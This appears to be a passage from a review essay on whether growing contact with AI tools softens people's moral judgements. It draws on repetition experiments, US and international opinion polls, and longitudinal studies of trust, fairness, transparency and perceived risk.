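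Other versions of the experiment found effects of roughly similar size. When 807 people saw identical headlines that different social media users had apparently posted, the gap was 3.09 points and *dz* was 0.15. The effect was no smaller when people imagined that their ratings would be public, although Brady and Effron had expected this to help them resist it. In the text-message study *dz* was 0.12, about half the figure for laboratory experiments with similar headlines.

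Pillai and colleagues suspect that such a small shift could still matter across millions of social media users. That depends on how many of them were already close to complaining, signing a petition or cancelling an account, because a fall of two points would change only those people's behaviour. There could be many such people after a national scandal, but an office of 30 clerks might have none. Longer exposure doesn't obviously change this. Even if the curve from the text-message study held for 10,000 viewings, far more than the researchers tested, the rating would fall by only about seven points.

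### When standards slip by degrees

People can get used to bad behaviour when the same wrong is repeated. They might also get used to it when it worsens in steps too small to notice, as the slippery-slope argument about surveillance supposes. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) reported evidence that people accept a gradual decline in behaviour more readily than a sudden one.

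In their first study, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected estimates of how much money it held. The jar always contained about $10. Participants earned 4% of any estimate they approved, but the computer checked one decision in ten, and they lost $5 if they had approved an estimate that was off by more than 10%. For half of them, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups saw the same inflated estimates in the last six rounds. The group that had seen a gradual rise approved 52% of them, and the other group approved 24%.

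This finding is no longer safe to use. In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors account for the data in their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original result. He said he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he had never had the raw data for any of them. The *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* page in FORRT's index of replications lists one failed replication of the paper, which may be the same one, and no successful ones.

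Separate research looks at whether people themselves slide into cheating. Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment by Welsh and colleagues in which 73 students solved maths problems for cash. One group could earn $2.50 per correct answer in every round, another earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50, and a third started at 25 cents, with the prize rising each round. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *the slippery slope is all downhill* reports the researchers' conclusion that people are more likely to behave unethically when temptation grows gradually. But the experiment was small, and giving in to temptation is different from tolerating what an employer or a government does.

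The experimental case for gradual numbing is therefore much weaker than it looked in 2009. Other kinds of slippery slope, such as the council's route to cheap face recognition, don't depend on numbing.

### From headlines to AI tools

The moral repetition effect probably applies most directly to news about AI. There is no obvious reason why headlines about AI companies should affect readers differently from headlines about cosmetics companies. Someone who reads the same report ten times in a fortnight, such as one about a wrongful arrest after a false face recognition match, may become slightly less outraged and slightly surer that the story is true.

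Using an AI tool is different from taking part in these experiments, where participants read a plain statement that somebody had done something bad. A clerk in a benefits office sees a column on a screen that helps her get through her files, but she doesn't see the claimant who can't pay the rent, so she feels no anger for repetition to blunt. If she comes to approve of the tool, the reason may be that it saves her time, that she has seen it get cases right, or that she has a motive to excuse something she depends on. The headline experiments test none of these explanations. They also leave out the tool's failures, which could make a regular user warier.

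The starting points differ too. Participants in the text-message study rated even new headlines at about 81 out of 100 for wrongness, and hardly anyone would defend the behaviour in them. Opinion about fraud flags is divided from the start, and much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how often the flags are wrong. Participants also did not rate how risky or opaque anything was, and someone might come to find a tool less offensive without changing their view of its risks, or the reverse.

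The principle that contact can soften a moral judgement without improving it does carry over to AI. A reader who sees a headline for the eighth time learns almost nothing new about what the company did. So when regular users of an AI tool find it more acceptable than newcomers do, part of the difference could be habit, even if most of it is learning. The experiments don't measure how large that part is for AI, and their small effects are a reason not to assume it is large.

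Effron's result with reasoned judgement suggests a possible remedy. If the effect of repetition comes mainly from dulled feeling, a yearly review in which clerks had to give written reasons for keeping the tool might avoid much of it. The reasons would have to concern the tool and its errors, because accepting "nobody minds it any more" as a reason would let habit influence the decision again.

A direct test would vary how much contact people have with an AI practice itself. Researchers could let one group of trainee clerks work with the fraud flags for a day and another for two months, give both groups the same figures on the tool's errors, and then ask how fair the tool was. The second group would still learn things that the figures left out, so the researchers would also need to control which cases the trainees saw.

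Such a test would have to be very large to detect an effect as small as the one for headlines. In the headline experiments, each person rated both familiar and new wrongs, so researchers could compare ratings from the same person. With a single tool, they would have to compare separate groups, and different people's ratings of the same thing vary a great deal. In the British experiment, ratings of a single headline had a standard deviation of about 29 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 3,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1.87 points. Asking everyone for a rating beforehand would reduce the number, perhaps considerably. But a study of 100 clerks that only compared two groups at the end would almost certainly miss an effect of this size, so finding no difference would be very weak evidence that habit had no effect.

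## Repeated surveys of the public as AI use has spread

Several American pollsters have repeated the same questions about AI over the past few years. On most measures, opinion has stayed level or cooled, while use has grown quickly. If contact with AI tools softened people's views and nothing else changed, opinion should have warmed. Most of these trends come from *repeated cross-sections*, which survey a new sample each time and compare the totals. They show how the country's opinion has moved, but not which people changed their minds or why.

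### More use and cooler opinion

Bentley University and the polling firm Gallup run a yearly survey on business and society. For the latest one, Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 American adults between 4 and 11 May 2026. According to *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026), 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. But 39% said that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 and close to the 40% who said so in 2023. Gallup also asked, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (Bentley University, *Business in Society Report 2026*, 2026). The share answering "a lot" or "some" fell from 31% to 27% in a year.

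In Bentley-Gallup's *New report shows public desire for businesses to speak out hits new low* (2024), Stephanie Marken of Gallup said that concern about AI's harmfulness had decreased as Americans became more familiar with it. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) concludes instead that people see more risk as they become better informed. Research!America asks people to choose between a statement about AI's benefits to their lives and one about its risks, and the share choosing risk rose from about 33% to 49% over four surveys. Both explanations rest on two trends that coincided, and Gallup's no longer fit the data once concern rose again while self-rated knowledge kept rising.

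Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March 2026, repeated several questions from April 2025. The share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Views on trust and transparency hardly changed. In 2026, 21% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, and 76% thought businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

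Some of that last rise may have come from people who previously had no view, rather than from people who went from comfort to distrust. The share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. The same may be true in Britain, where the Office for National Statistics found that adults were more likely to see greater risks than benefits in AI in June 2026 than in August 2024, while "don't know" answers fell to 5%, from 12% in November 2023.

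*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, from Rutgers University's National AI Opinion Monitor, reports that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool by summer 2026, up from 50% in late 2024. Confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46%. The researchers surveyed 4,767 people in the first survey and 5,154 in the latest, which ran from 5 July to 1 August 2026. They filled quotas from online panels instead of sampling at random, so the exact percentages are less reliable than Gallup's.

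Overall confidence held steady at 46%, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which seems a likelier cause than anything people learned from using chatbots.

### Age groups that moved in opposite directions

The Pew Research Center has run the American series with the most surveys, six since November 2021. Each survey asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026) give the results by age in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

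Percentage of American adults more concerned than excited:

| Survey | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 41 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 43 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 59 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 56 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 52 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 47 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between December 2022 and summer 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT at 18% in 2023 and 44% in February 2026, though Pew changed the question slightly between the two surveys. Concern thus jumped when few adults had used ChatGPT, then stayed level while the share who had used it more than doubled.

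Since 2023, however, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup also found growing concern among the young. The share of under-30s who said AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. From 2025 to 2026, the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%.

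Young adults are also among the heaviest users. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 73% of those aged 18 to 29 used AI in their personal lives in November 2025, up from 54% in April. If using AI reliably made people comfortable with it, this group should have been among the first to become less concerned. But use also grew quickly among those aged 45 to 59, from 50% to 66%, and Pew's nearest age group did become less concerned. The age groups therefore give conflicting evidence on whether familiarity increases or reduces distrust.

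Concern about jobs may explain part of the difference. In Gallup's survey, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Someone looking for a first job can find a chatbot useful and still resent what it might do to their prospects. The age group's membership also changes, so a person aged 27 in 2021 had left it by 2026, and nearly two in five of the people in it in 2026 had been too young for Pew's 2021 survey.

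### Why the totals cannot isolate the effect of use

Within a single survey, people who use AI more usually trust it more. When NORC asked 1,090 adults in November 2025 how much they trusted information from AI, 5% said a lot and 45% said some. The combined share was 80% among daily users, 73% among weekly users, 56% among occasional users and 20% among people who never used AI in their personal lives. NORC says familiarity appears to build confidence.

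If using AI raised trust by the full gap between users and non-users, national trust should have climbed quickly. The share of people who never used AI personally fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. If people at each level of use had trusted AI as much in April as they did in November, the change in the size of these groups alone would have raised overall trust from about 43% to 50%. NORC asked about trust only once, so its own data can't test that prediction. Quinnipiac asked a similar question twice, eleven months apart, and found trust largely unchanged even though use had risen considerably. So either much of the gap in trust between users and non-users reflects who chooses to use AI, or something else pushed trust down at the same time.

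An invented population of 100 people shows why the totals can't be used to decide between these. In the first year, 30 people use AI, and 24 of them trust it. Of the 70 who don't use it, 14 trust it. Employers then require 30 non-users, including six who already trust AI, to start using it. If nobody changes their mind, trust among users falls from 80% to 50% (30 out of 60), while trust in the whole population stays at 38%.

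Now suppose that contact with AI leads another six of the new users to trust it, but a scandal makes six early users stop trusting it. Trust is again 50% among users and 38% in the whole population. Contact had an effect only in this second case, but two surveys with fresh samples would give the same results in both cases. Researchers could tell the cases apart only by questioning the same people again.

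New users probably differ from early ones. In the late-2024 survey, people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to use AI and to trust it, according to Rutgers University's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S*. In summer 2026, 31% of employed adults told the Rutgers researchers that their job required them to use AI.

The meaning of "AI" has also shifted. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes that the 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026, about three in ten Americans thought first of chatbots, and 8% thought of robots and science fiction. Pew had never asked this before, so there is no earlier figure to compare. Still, someone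 who was relaxed about speech recognition in 2021 and worried about chatbots in 2026 may not have changed their mind about either.

As a result, surveys may miss the tools that have become most normal. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure. Only 3% named search engines as the technology that came to mind when they thought of AI. If people stop thinking of a tool as AI once they are used to it, their growing comfort with it will not appear in answers to questions about "AI".

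Opinion of AI is more favourable in much of the rest of the world. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reproduces a series from the polling company Ipsos that asked people from 2022 to 2025 whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. Optimism rose over the period, but unevenly between countries. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents in China agreed, against 39% in the United States. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited and those in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos surveys people online, which in poorer countries tends to over-represent educated city dwellers, so some of the gap may come from the samples. Contact with AI alone does not easily explain such differences either, since Americans have had plenty of it.

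### One's own chatbot and the industry behind it

People can find AI tools useful and still distrust the companies that make them. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 30% said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said that chatbots hurt it. Only 49% of adults used chatbots, so about six in ten users reported a benefit and one in ten reported harm. Yet around six in ten adults were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Over the next 20 years, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% expected a positive one. Fewer people, 31%, expected a negative effect on themselves.

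Views of what AI can do have also moved separately from views of its harm. Between 2023 and 2026, the share telling Gallup that AI was worse than people at driving a car fell by seven percentage points, and the share saying so about medical advice fell by five. The share who thought AI did more harm than good dipped in that period, then returned almost to its 2023 level.

Trust in businesses' use of AI may have fallen as much because of people's views of business as because of their views of AI. In the year that it fell by four points, the share of Americans calling business a positive force in people's lives also fell by four, from 65% to 61%. Rising prices might lead a clerk to tell Gallup she has less trust in businesses' use of AI, even if she has grown used to the fraud tool in her benefits office.

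Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults conducted between 16 June and 19 July 2026. It compares heavy users, who had used AI many times in the past month or almost every day, with people who had not used it at all. Heavy users were less likely to expect AI's overall effect on the country to be negative (29%, against 54% of non-users). But the two groups were about equally likely to expect it to harm privacy and data security (69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users) and employment (57% and 58%). Similar shares also opposed new data centres in their area (60% and 64%).

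These figures are evidence against a general decline in worry about AI, though they cannot show how using it affects anyone's opinion. If heavy use does make people less worried, it seems to change their overall opinion of AI much more than their view of particular risks, such as the loss of privacy.

The national trends are even less informative about fairness, because pollsters seldom ask about it in the same words year after year. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, 32% trusted it that much to make unbiased decisions, and 23% to make ethical ones. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten people would let AI have the final say, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, parole, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. For each of these decisions,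 between 45% and 54% said AI should have no role. A rise in trust in chatbots' answers would therefore not mean that people had come to accept AI deciding benefit claims.

### Feeling informed

Many people who say they understand AI do poorly when tested. The share of adults who told the Rutgers researchers they understood the basics of how AI works rose from 50% in late 2024 to 59% in 2026. When the researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%. Guessing every answer would give about 50%, though unanswered statements could lower the score. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, and their average score was 49%.

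Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concludes that using AI appears to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. That is plausible, but confident people may also have been quicker to start using AI. The quiz may also miss some of what daily users know. Someone who has asked a chatbot hundreds of questions about tax may have a good idea of which answers it gets wrong without knowing how it works. Even so, the scores show that Gallup's finding that 70% call themselves knowledgeable should not be taken to mean that 70% are.

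People who feel informed about AI are sometimes more worried about it. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

### Using it every day and worrying about it

People can evidently use AI routinely while remaining critical of it. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. The share of adults who said they were angry about it had risen from 19% to 30% since late 2024. Some daily users have to use AI for their jobs, and others may be resigned to it. This is consistent with May and Finch's account, in which practices can become routine without people approving of them.

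People can use AI without fully trusting it and not contradict themselves, though pollsters often present the gap between use and trust as a contradiction. About half of Quinnipiac's respondents thought they could trust AI's information "only some of the time", which is a reasonable view of a tool that is sometimes wrong. Someone who holds that view, asks a chatbot about a symptom and then checks the answer elsewhere is using AI sensibly.

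Few national surveys ask whether people check the answers AI gives them. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 28% of adults had asked a chatbot about a medical symptom or medication in the past week, and that one in four acted on the answer without checking it elsewhere. A single survey can't show whether checking has become rarer, and this one comes from an organisation that hosts policy discussions about AI. Checking may also be hard. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll from July and August, only 20% of adults said it was easy to verify whether information from AI was accurate.

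People who still worry about AI may not keep checking its answers, partly because of what they worry about. Lost jobs, lost privacy and a nearby data centre are reasons to dislike AI, but not to doubt a particular answer. A clerk in the benefits office could tell a pollster that AI does more harm than good and then follow the next forty fraud flags without opening a file.

There is better evidence that the public still questions how institutions should use AI. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation of AI, and in the Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate it. These results suggest that Americans as a whole have not become ethically complacent about AI. But the pollsters raised the subject, and people who voice concerns when asked may not raise them on their own, such as a clerk who thinks the fraud flags need stricter rules but hasn't mentioned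 it at work for two years.

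## Studies of familiarity and perceived fairness, transparency and risk

A poll that interviews a new sample each year cannot show whether a clerk who once complained about fraud flags has changed her mind. Researchers can compare people who know AI well with people who don't, which gives a *between-person* difference, or question the same people again as their contact with AI grows, which gives a *within-person* change.

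Heavy users of an AI tool can trust AI more than their colleagues do even if using it has not raised their trust. In an invented office, ten clerks rate their trust in AI just before their employer offers them an optional drafting tool. Four give a rating of 8 out of 10 and six give a 3. The four who already trust AI start using the tool every day, and so does one of the others, because her manager asks her to. A year later, all ten give the same ratings as before, so the five heavy users average 7 and the other five average 3. A researcher who visited only then could truthfully report that heavy users trust AI much more. The researcher would find the same four-point gap if all ten clerks had lost a point of trust during the year.

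Following people over time brings a different problem, because some of them stop answering. If two of the clerks who gave a 3 drop out, the average among the rest rises from 5 to 5.5, again without anyone changing their mind. When people do change their minds, the cause may be a scandal or a better version of the tool rather than familiarity. The most useful comparison is between people whose contact with AI grew and people whose contact stayed the same over the same period.

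Such comparisons are rare. According to the review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), 88 of the 128 most cited articles on the subject measured trust only once.

### Trust in the same people over time

Early experiments suggested that contact with an algorithm could make people judge it more harshly. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey used the term *algorithm aversion* for their finding that people who had watched a statistical model make predictions were less willing to bet money on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human. Later work suggested that the aversion could fade. Ibrahim Filiz and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who forecast share prices over many rounds, with feedback after each, came to rely on an algorithm more. Those programs did one narrow task and their errors were easy to see,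 whereas people who use a chatbot often can't tell when it is wrong.

Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, found both reactions to a more recent tool. They followed 71 computer science students in San Diego who were learning to use GitHub Copilot, which writes and explains code. About half had never used it. The students answered the same six questions before an 80-minute lecture on Copilot, straight after it, and after a ten-day project adding a feature to a large program with Copilot's help.

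Shah and colleagues conclude that trust rose on average, but the rise was slight. Average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" went from 2.96 to 3.08 to 3.15 on a five-point scale, and neither increase was statistically significant. Individual students' trust changed much more than the average. 28 students said their trust had risen during the project, 26 said it had fallen, and 17 reported no change. Of the 35 students whose trust had risen during the lecture, 14 then lost trust during the project.

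Students who gained trust most often mentioned correct code, and incorrect code was among the most common reasons for losing it. This looks more like learning than habit, because the students were reacting to what the tool had done. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), by Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, analyzed 230,576 Reddit posts and also found that personal experience was the most common reason for trusting or distrusting generative AI. But ten days gave the San Diego students little time to stop noticing Copilot's mistakes, so the study is a poor test of whether habit sets in later.

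In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a still shorter trial at Google DeepMind, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly decided whether the chatbot adapted to personal information about the user. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. But everyone had the same number of sessions, so the researchers estimated the effect of exposure by comparing earlier days with later ones, not through random assignment. They also excluded anyone who missed a day, which may have removed some of the people who liked the chatbot least.

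The *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen, covers a longer period, with six surveys of an American sample taken two months apart between September 2024 and July 2025. Luther and Sarigül report in *From Tools to Companions?* that people increasingly saw AI as a tool, although the researchers had expected them to see it increasingly as a social partner. Their intention to use AI started high and then declined, with a small recovery. If this is normalisation, people got used to AI without becoming keener to use it.

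Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or social actor?*, used four of the surveys to study how credible active users found AI. They tested whether seeing AI as a tool or as a social partner affected its credibility by changing how intelligent it seemed and how much people enjoyed using it. Comparisons between people in the same survey fitted that explanation. But a model that separates each person's usual level from their changes over time did not support it within individuals. Credibility may still depend on these things, since a few hundred people whose views hardly changed would give the model little to detect. Still, someone who saw only one of the surveys could easily mistake a difference between people for a process within them.

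The Tübingen data also show how drop-out can look like adoption. In Henestrosa's draft *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (2025), the share of respondents who use AI rises from 76% in the first survey to 89% in the last, while the sample shrinks from 1,007 people to 514. The number of users therefore falls from about 766 to about 459, and the number of non-users from about 241 to about 55. Some non-users probably did start using AI, but the figures would be the same if none had and 77% of non-users had left the study, compared with 40% of users. The draft's notes also mention excluding non-users who did not intend to start.

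Different kinds of trust may also have different consequences. In *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed American employees three times. They distinguished calculative trust, which comes from weighing benefits against drawbacks, from cognitive trust, which rests on beliefs about competence, and affective trust, which is emotional. Each kind tended to feed the next, and the influence also ran in the other direction. Only calculative trust predicted later critical thinking about AI. If that holds up, a clerk who trusts the fraud tool because she has weighed its record may be more likely to keep questioning it than a colleague who feels comfortable with it. But models of this type can mix differences between people with changes within them, unless researchers separate the two as Klein and Utz did. The employees who weigh benefits against drawbacks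 may be people who think critically about everything.

### Fairness

Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026), in *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, asked 3,915 Dutch adults whether more automated decision-making in healthcare would be fairer, and how familiar they were with generative AI, ChatGPT, deepfakes, algorithms and chatbots. Those who were more familiar with them expected somewhat more fairness, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, education and several other differences.

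Familiarity was only weakly linked to perceived fairness. The average fairness rating was 3.10 on a seven-point scale, so most people were sceptical. A familiarity score one standard deviation higher, or about 1.7 points out of seven, predicted a fairness rating only about 0.12 points higher (0.081 × 1.50). The corresponding difference for confidence that doctors can tell AI-generated content from human writing was slightly larger, at about 0.17 points. People may have been judging the doctor who would supervise the system as much as the system itself.

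The question was also about a general future policy. Someone could agree that automated decisions would be fairer because they think doctors treat patients badly, without having any particular tool in mind. For the same reason, a benefits clerk who thinks claims officers favour some claimants might approve of fraud flags on the day they are introduced.

Knowing more about AI is different from having more contact with it. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), found that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it. These people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at what it could do, but they did not think it was more capable or more ethical than better-informed people did. Willingness to use AI is therefore a poor guide to how fair people think it is.

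Westerbeek and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that people with higher AI literacy expected automated decisions to be slightly fairer and more helpful. But they asked people to rate their own understanding, whereas Tully and colleagues tested what people knew. Self-rated and tested understanding can differ widely, as they did among daily users in the Rutgers survey. So people who feel they understand AI may view it more favourably even if people who do understand it are more cautious. The studies also measured different outcomes, since Westerbeek and colleagues measured whether people expected AI to be fair and helpful, and Tully and colleagues measured whether people wanted to use it.

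*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a small German study in which students and staff at one institute answered three surveys over about six months. The share who called AI-written theses "cheating" fell from 67% to 39%, then rose to 70%, which seems at first to show a moral judgement softening and then hardening again. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96% over the same period.

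These percentages are not evidence that familiarity changed anyone's moral views, because people joined and left between surveys. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, of whom 14, 14 and 16 called AI-written theses cheating. At least 15 of the 36 people in the second survey must have been new. If all 21 original participants came back with their views unchanged, and none of the 15 newcomers called it cheating, the share would fall to 14 out of 36, or 39%. If those 15 then left and two people who did call it cheating joined, the share would be 16 out of 23, or 70%. This is only one possible explanation, but it produces the same figures without anyone changing their mind.

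Comparisons between different people weakly suggest that views of a tool's fairness soften with familiarity, but none of these studies shows that the same people come to see a tool as fairer as they get used to it. Westerbeek and colleagues used the first of six planned surveys of a Dutch panel. The later surveys could help if the researchers check whether fairness ratings rose more among people whose familiarity grew than among people whose familiarity stayed the same.

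### Transparency

Studies of transparency can measure whether people think a tool's workings are disclosed, whether they feel they understand it, or whether they want explanations from it. Someone might feel they understand a tool and not want explanations, even if its makers disclose nothing.

In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) developed a ten-item trust scale and gave it to 934 Chinese adults. People with higher overall scores used AI more often. But three of the ten items, which the researchers call *transparency-grounded trust*, measure whether people would trust AI tools more if the tools explained how they work, explained their outputs or gave sources, not whether people think AI is transparent. A person who distrusts chatbots because they find them completely opaque could strongly agree with all three items and so raise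 their overall trust score.

These items measure demand for transparency, and they relate to use differently from the rest of the scale. Lai and colleagues put all three parts of the scale into the same model and found that, among people who thought AI equally capable and equally caring, those who wanted more transparency tended to use it less often and for fewer purposes.

Heavy users' weaker demand for explanations could be a sign of habituation, if people who use AI every day stop wondering how it works. It could also mean that people who want explanations avoid tools that don't provide them, or that frequent users have found tools that already give sources. These possibilities call for different responses. A company that wanted to reassure people who stay away might add explanations, while an employer worried about habituation might need to remind regular users to read them. Lai and colleagues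 collected all their survey answers in a single month, so they could not tell whether the heavy use or the weaker demand came first.

Responses from the San Diego students give some evidence of change within the same people. One of the six statements was that they understood Copilot's behaviour well enough to predict what it would do next. Average agreement rose from 2.59 to 3.58 during the lecture, by far the largest change in the study. The further rise to 3.83 after the project was not statistically significant.

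Most of the gain therefore came from 80 minutes in a classroom, before the students had used Copilot for much. The instructor explained how language models produce text, including why the same request can give different answers, and showed Copilot both making mistakes and getting things right. Shah and colleagues measured only whether the students felt they could predict Copilot's behaviour better, though the students may well have learned to do so. Despite this sense of understanding, the students then split almost evenly between gaining and losing trust in the tool.

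These studies are poorly suited to detecting whether familiarity makes AI tools seem more transparent. Teaching people about a tool can make them feel that they understand it, and frequent users may ask for fewer explanations, but neither shows that familiarity makes a tool seem more transparent. There is no clear evidence that people judge a tool's transparency more or less favourably as they get used to it. A fall in demand for explanations would be worrying only if people still had reason to want them.

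### Risk

In the Dutch healthcare study, people who were more familiar with forms of AI perceived more risk as well as more fairness. On average, people rated the risk of more automated decision-making in healthcare at 4.82 out of seven. Ratings were about 0.11 points higher for each standard deviation of familiarity. People who used chatbots more for health questions perceived less risk, with ratings about 0.18 points lower for each standard deviation of use.

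The two results are compatible, because the familiarity scale covered much more than hands-on use. A person may know about deepfakes from news reports on fraud, and learning about algorithms may mean learning how they can go wrong. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may have had helpful answers before, or may have been relaxed about AI from the start. Very few people did this often (the average was 1.33 on a scale where 1 meant never), so the result depends heavily on a minority who may be unusual in other ways.

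An older American study also found that the effect of familiarity depended on what people were familiar with. *Adopting AI: How Familiarity Breeds Both Trust and Contempt* (2023), by Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and colleagues, used surveys from 2018 and 2020 about AI in self-driving vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. People who were more familiar with AI and similar technologies supported every use more, except weapons. But people were less supportive of AI that would directly affect their own lives, especially if it would take over a task they already knew how to do.

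Experience of the task may therefore counteract the effect of experience with AI. A clerk who has judged housing claims for 20 years knows how much a file can leave out, and could see risks in the fraud tool that a new colleague would miss. After five years with the tool, most of the staff might never have judged a claim without it. Turnover alone could then lead the staff as a whole to see less risk in the tool.

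People's attitudes to AI also reflect general outlooks that have little to do with how much they use it. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026), in *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, analysed three surveys of 8,806 people in six European countries. Those with more trust in political institutions, especially the European Union, had more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI. This is a stable difference between people, so it does not show that someone who gains trust in the EU becomes more relaxed about AI.

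Bergdahl and Latikka (2023) appear to have studied the same sample earlier. Their samples in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland total exactly 8,806 people, which suggests that this was the panel's size at the start. They found that people were more positive about AI if their basic psychological needs were met, including a sense of choice over what they do. In a separate Finnish study of 828 people surveyed twice, a sense of choice and of connection to others both predicted more positive attitudes. So a clerk whose manager makes her use a tool may react to it differently from a clerk who chose it, even if they handle the same number of files. Studies that measure only the amount of contact would record the two as equally familiar.

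Views of AI's risks also vary with what AI is used for. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of 251 studies, Biały, Elliot and Meckin note that people tend to support AI that assists human experts, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical of AI that replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. Repeated surveys suggest that people can continue to distinguish between uses as AI spreads. According to *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), acceptance of AI in Switzerland fell for four of seven kinds of decision between early 2022 and summer 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

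In Germany, the Weizenbaum Institute found that positive views of AI rose from 27% in 2023 to 37% in 2025. *Monitor Digital Working Society* (Marcinkowski, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,647 people in January 2026, in the third of four planned rounds. Reservations about AI in state security and political decisions had since increased, while views of its effect on people's own occupations stayed stable and slightly favourable. The paper presents these as changes in representative samples rather than in individuals, so they could come from people changing their minds or from differences in who answered.

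The evidence on risk better fits the idea that people judge AI by context than the idea that their attitudes generally soften or harden. Hands-on use is associated with lower perceived risk in one Dutch survey, wider familiarity is associated with higher perceived risk, and the kind of decision also matters. We still lack evidence that a person's sense of risk changes because their contact with AI has grown. The Tübingen project may supply some. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes a plan to test whether a person who finds their AI creepier than usual in one survey trusts it less in the next, and whether that affects how much they delegate to it.

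Interviews suggest that people can also make these distinctions from one task to the next. Lai and colleagues drew on 68 short interviews with students and teachers at a Chinese high school, many of whom were more careful when a mistake would matter. One was happy to use AI-generated drafts for unimportant work but checked specialised answers against academic sources. Another worried little about AI-written fiction but considerably more about AI-written news. A survey would have missed these differences if it had asked either of them for a single rating of AI's riskiness or looked for a single trend as they became more familiar with AI.

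## Experiments on how carefully people check AI

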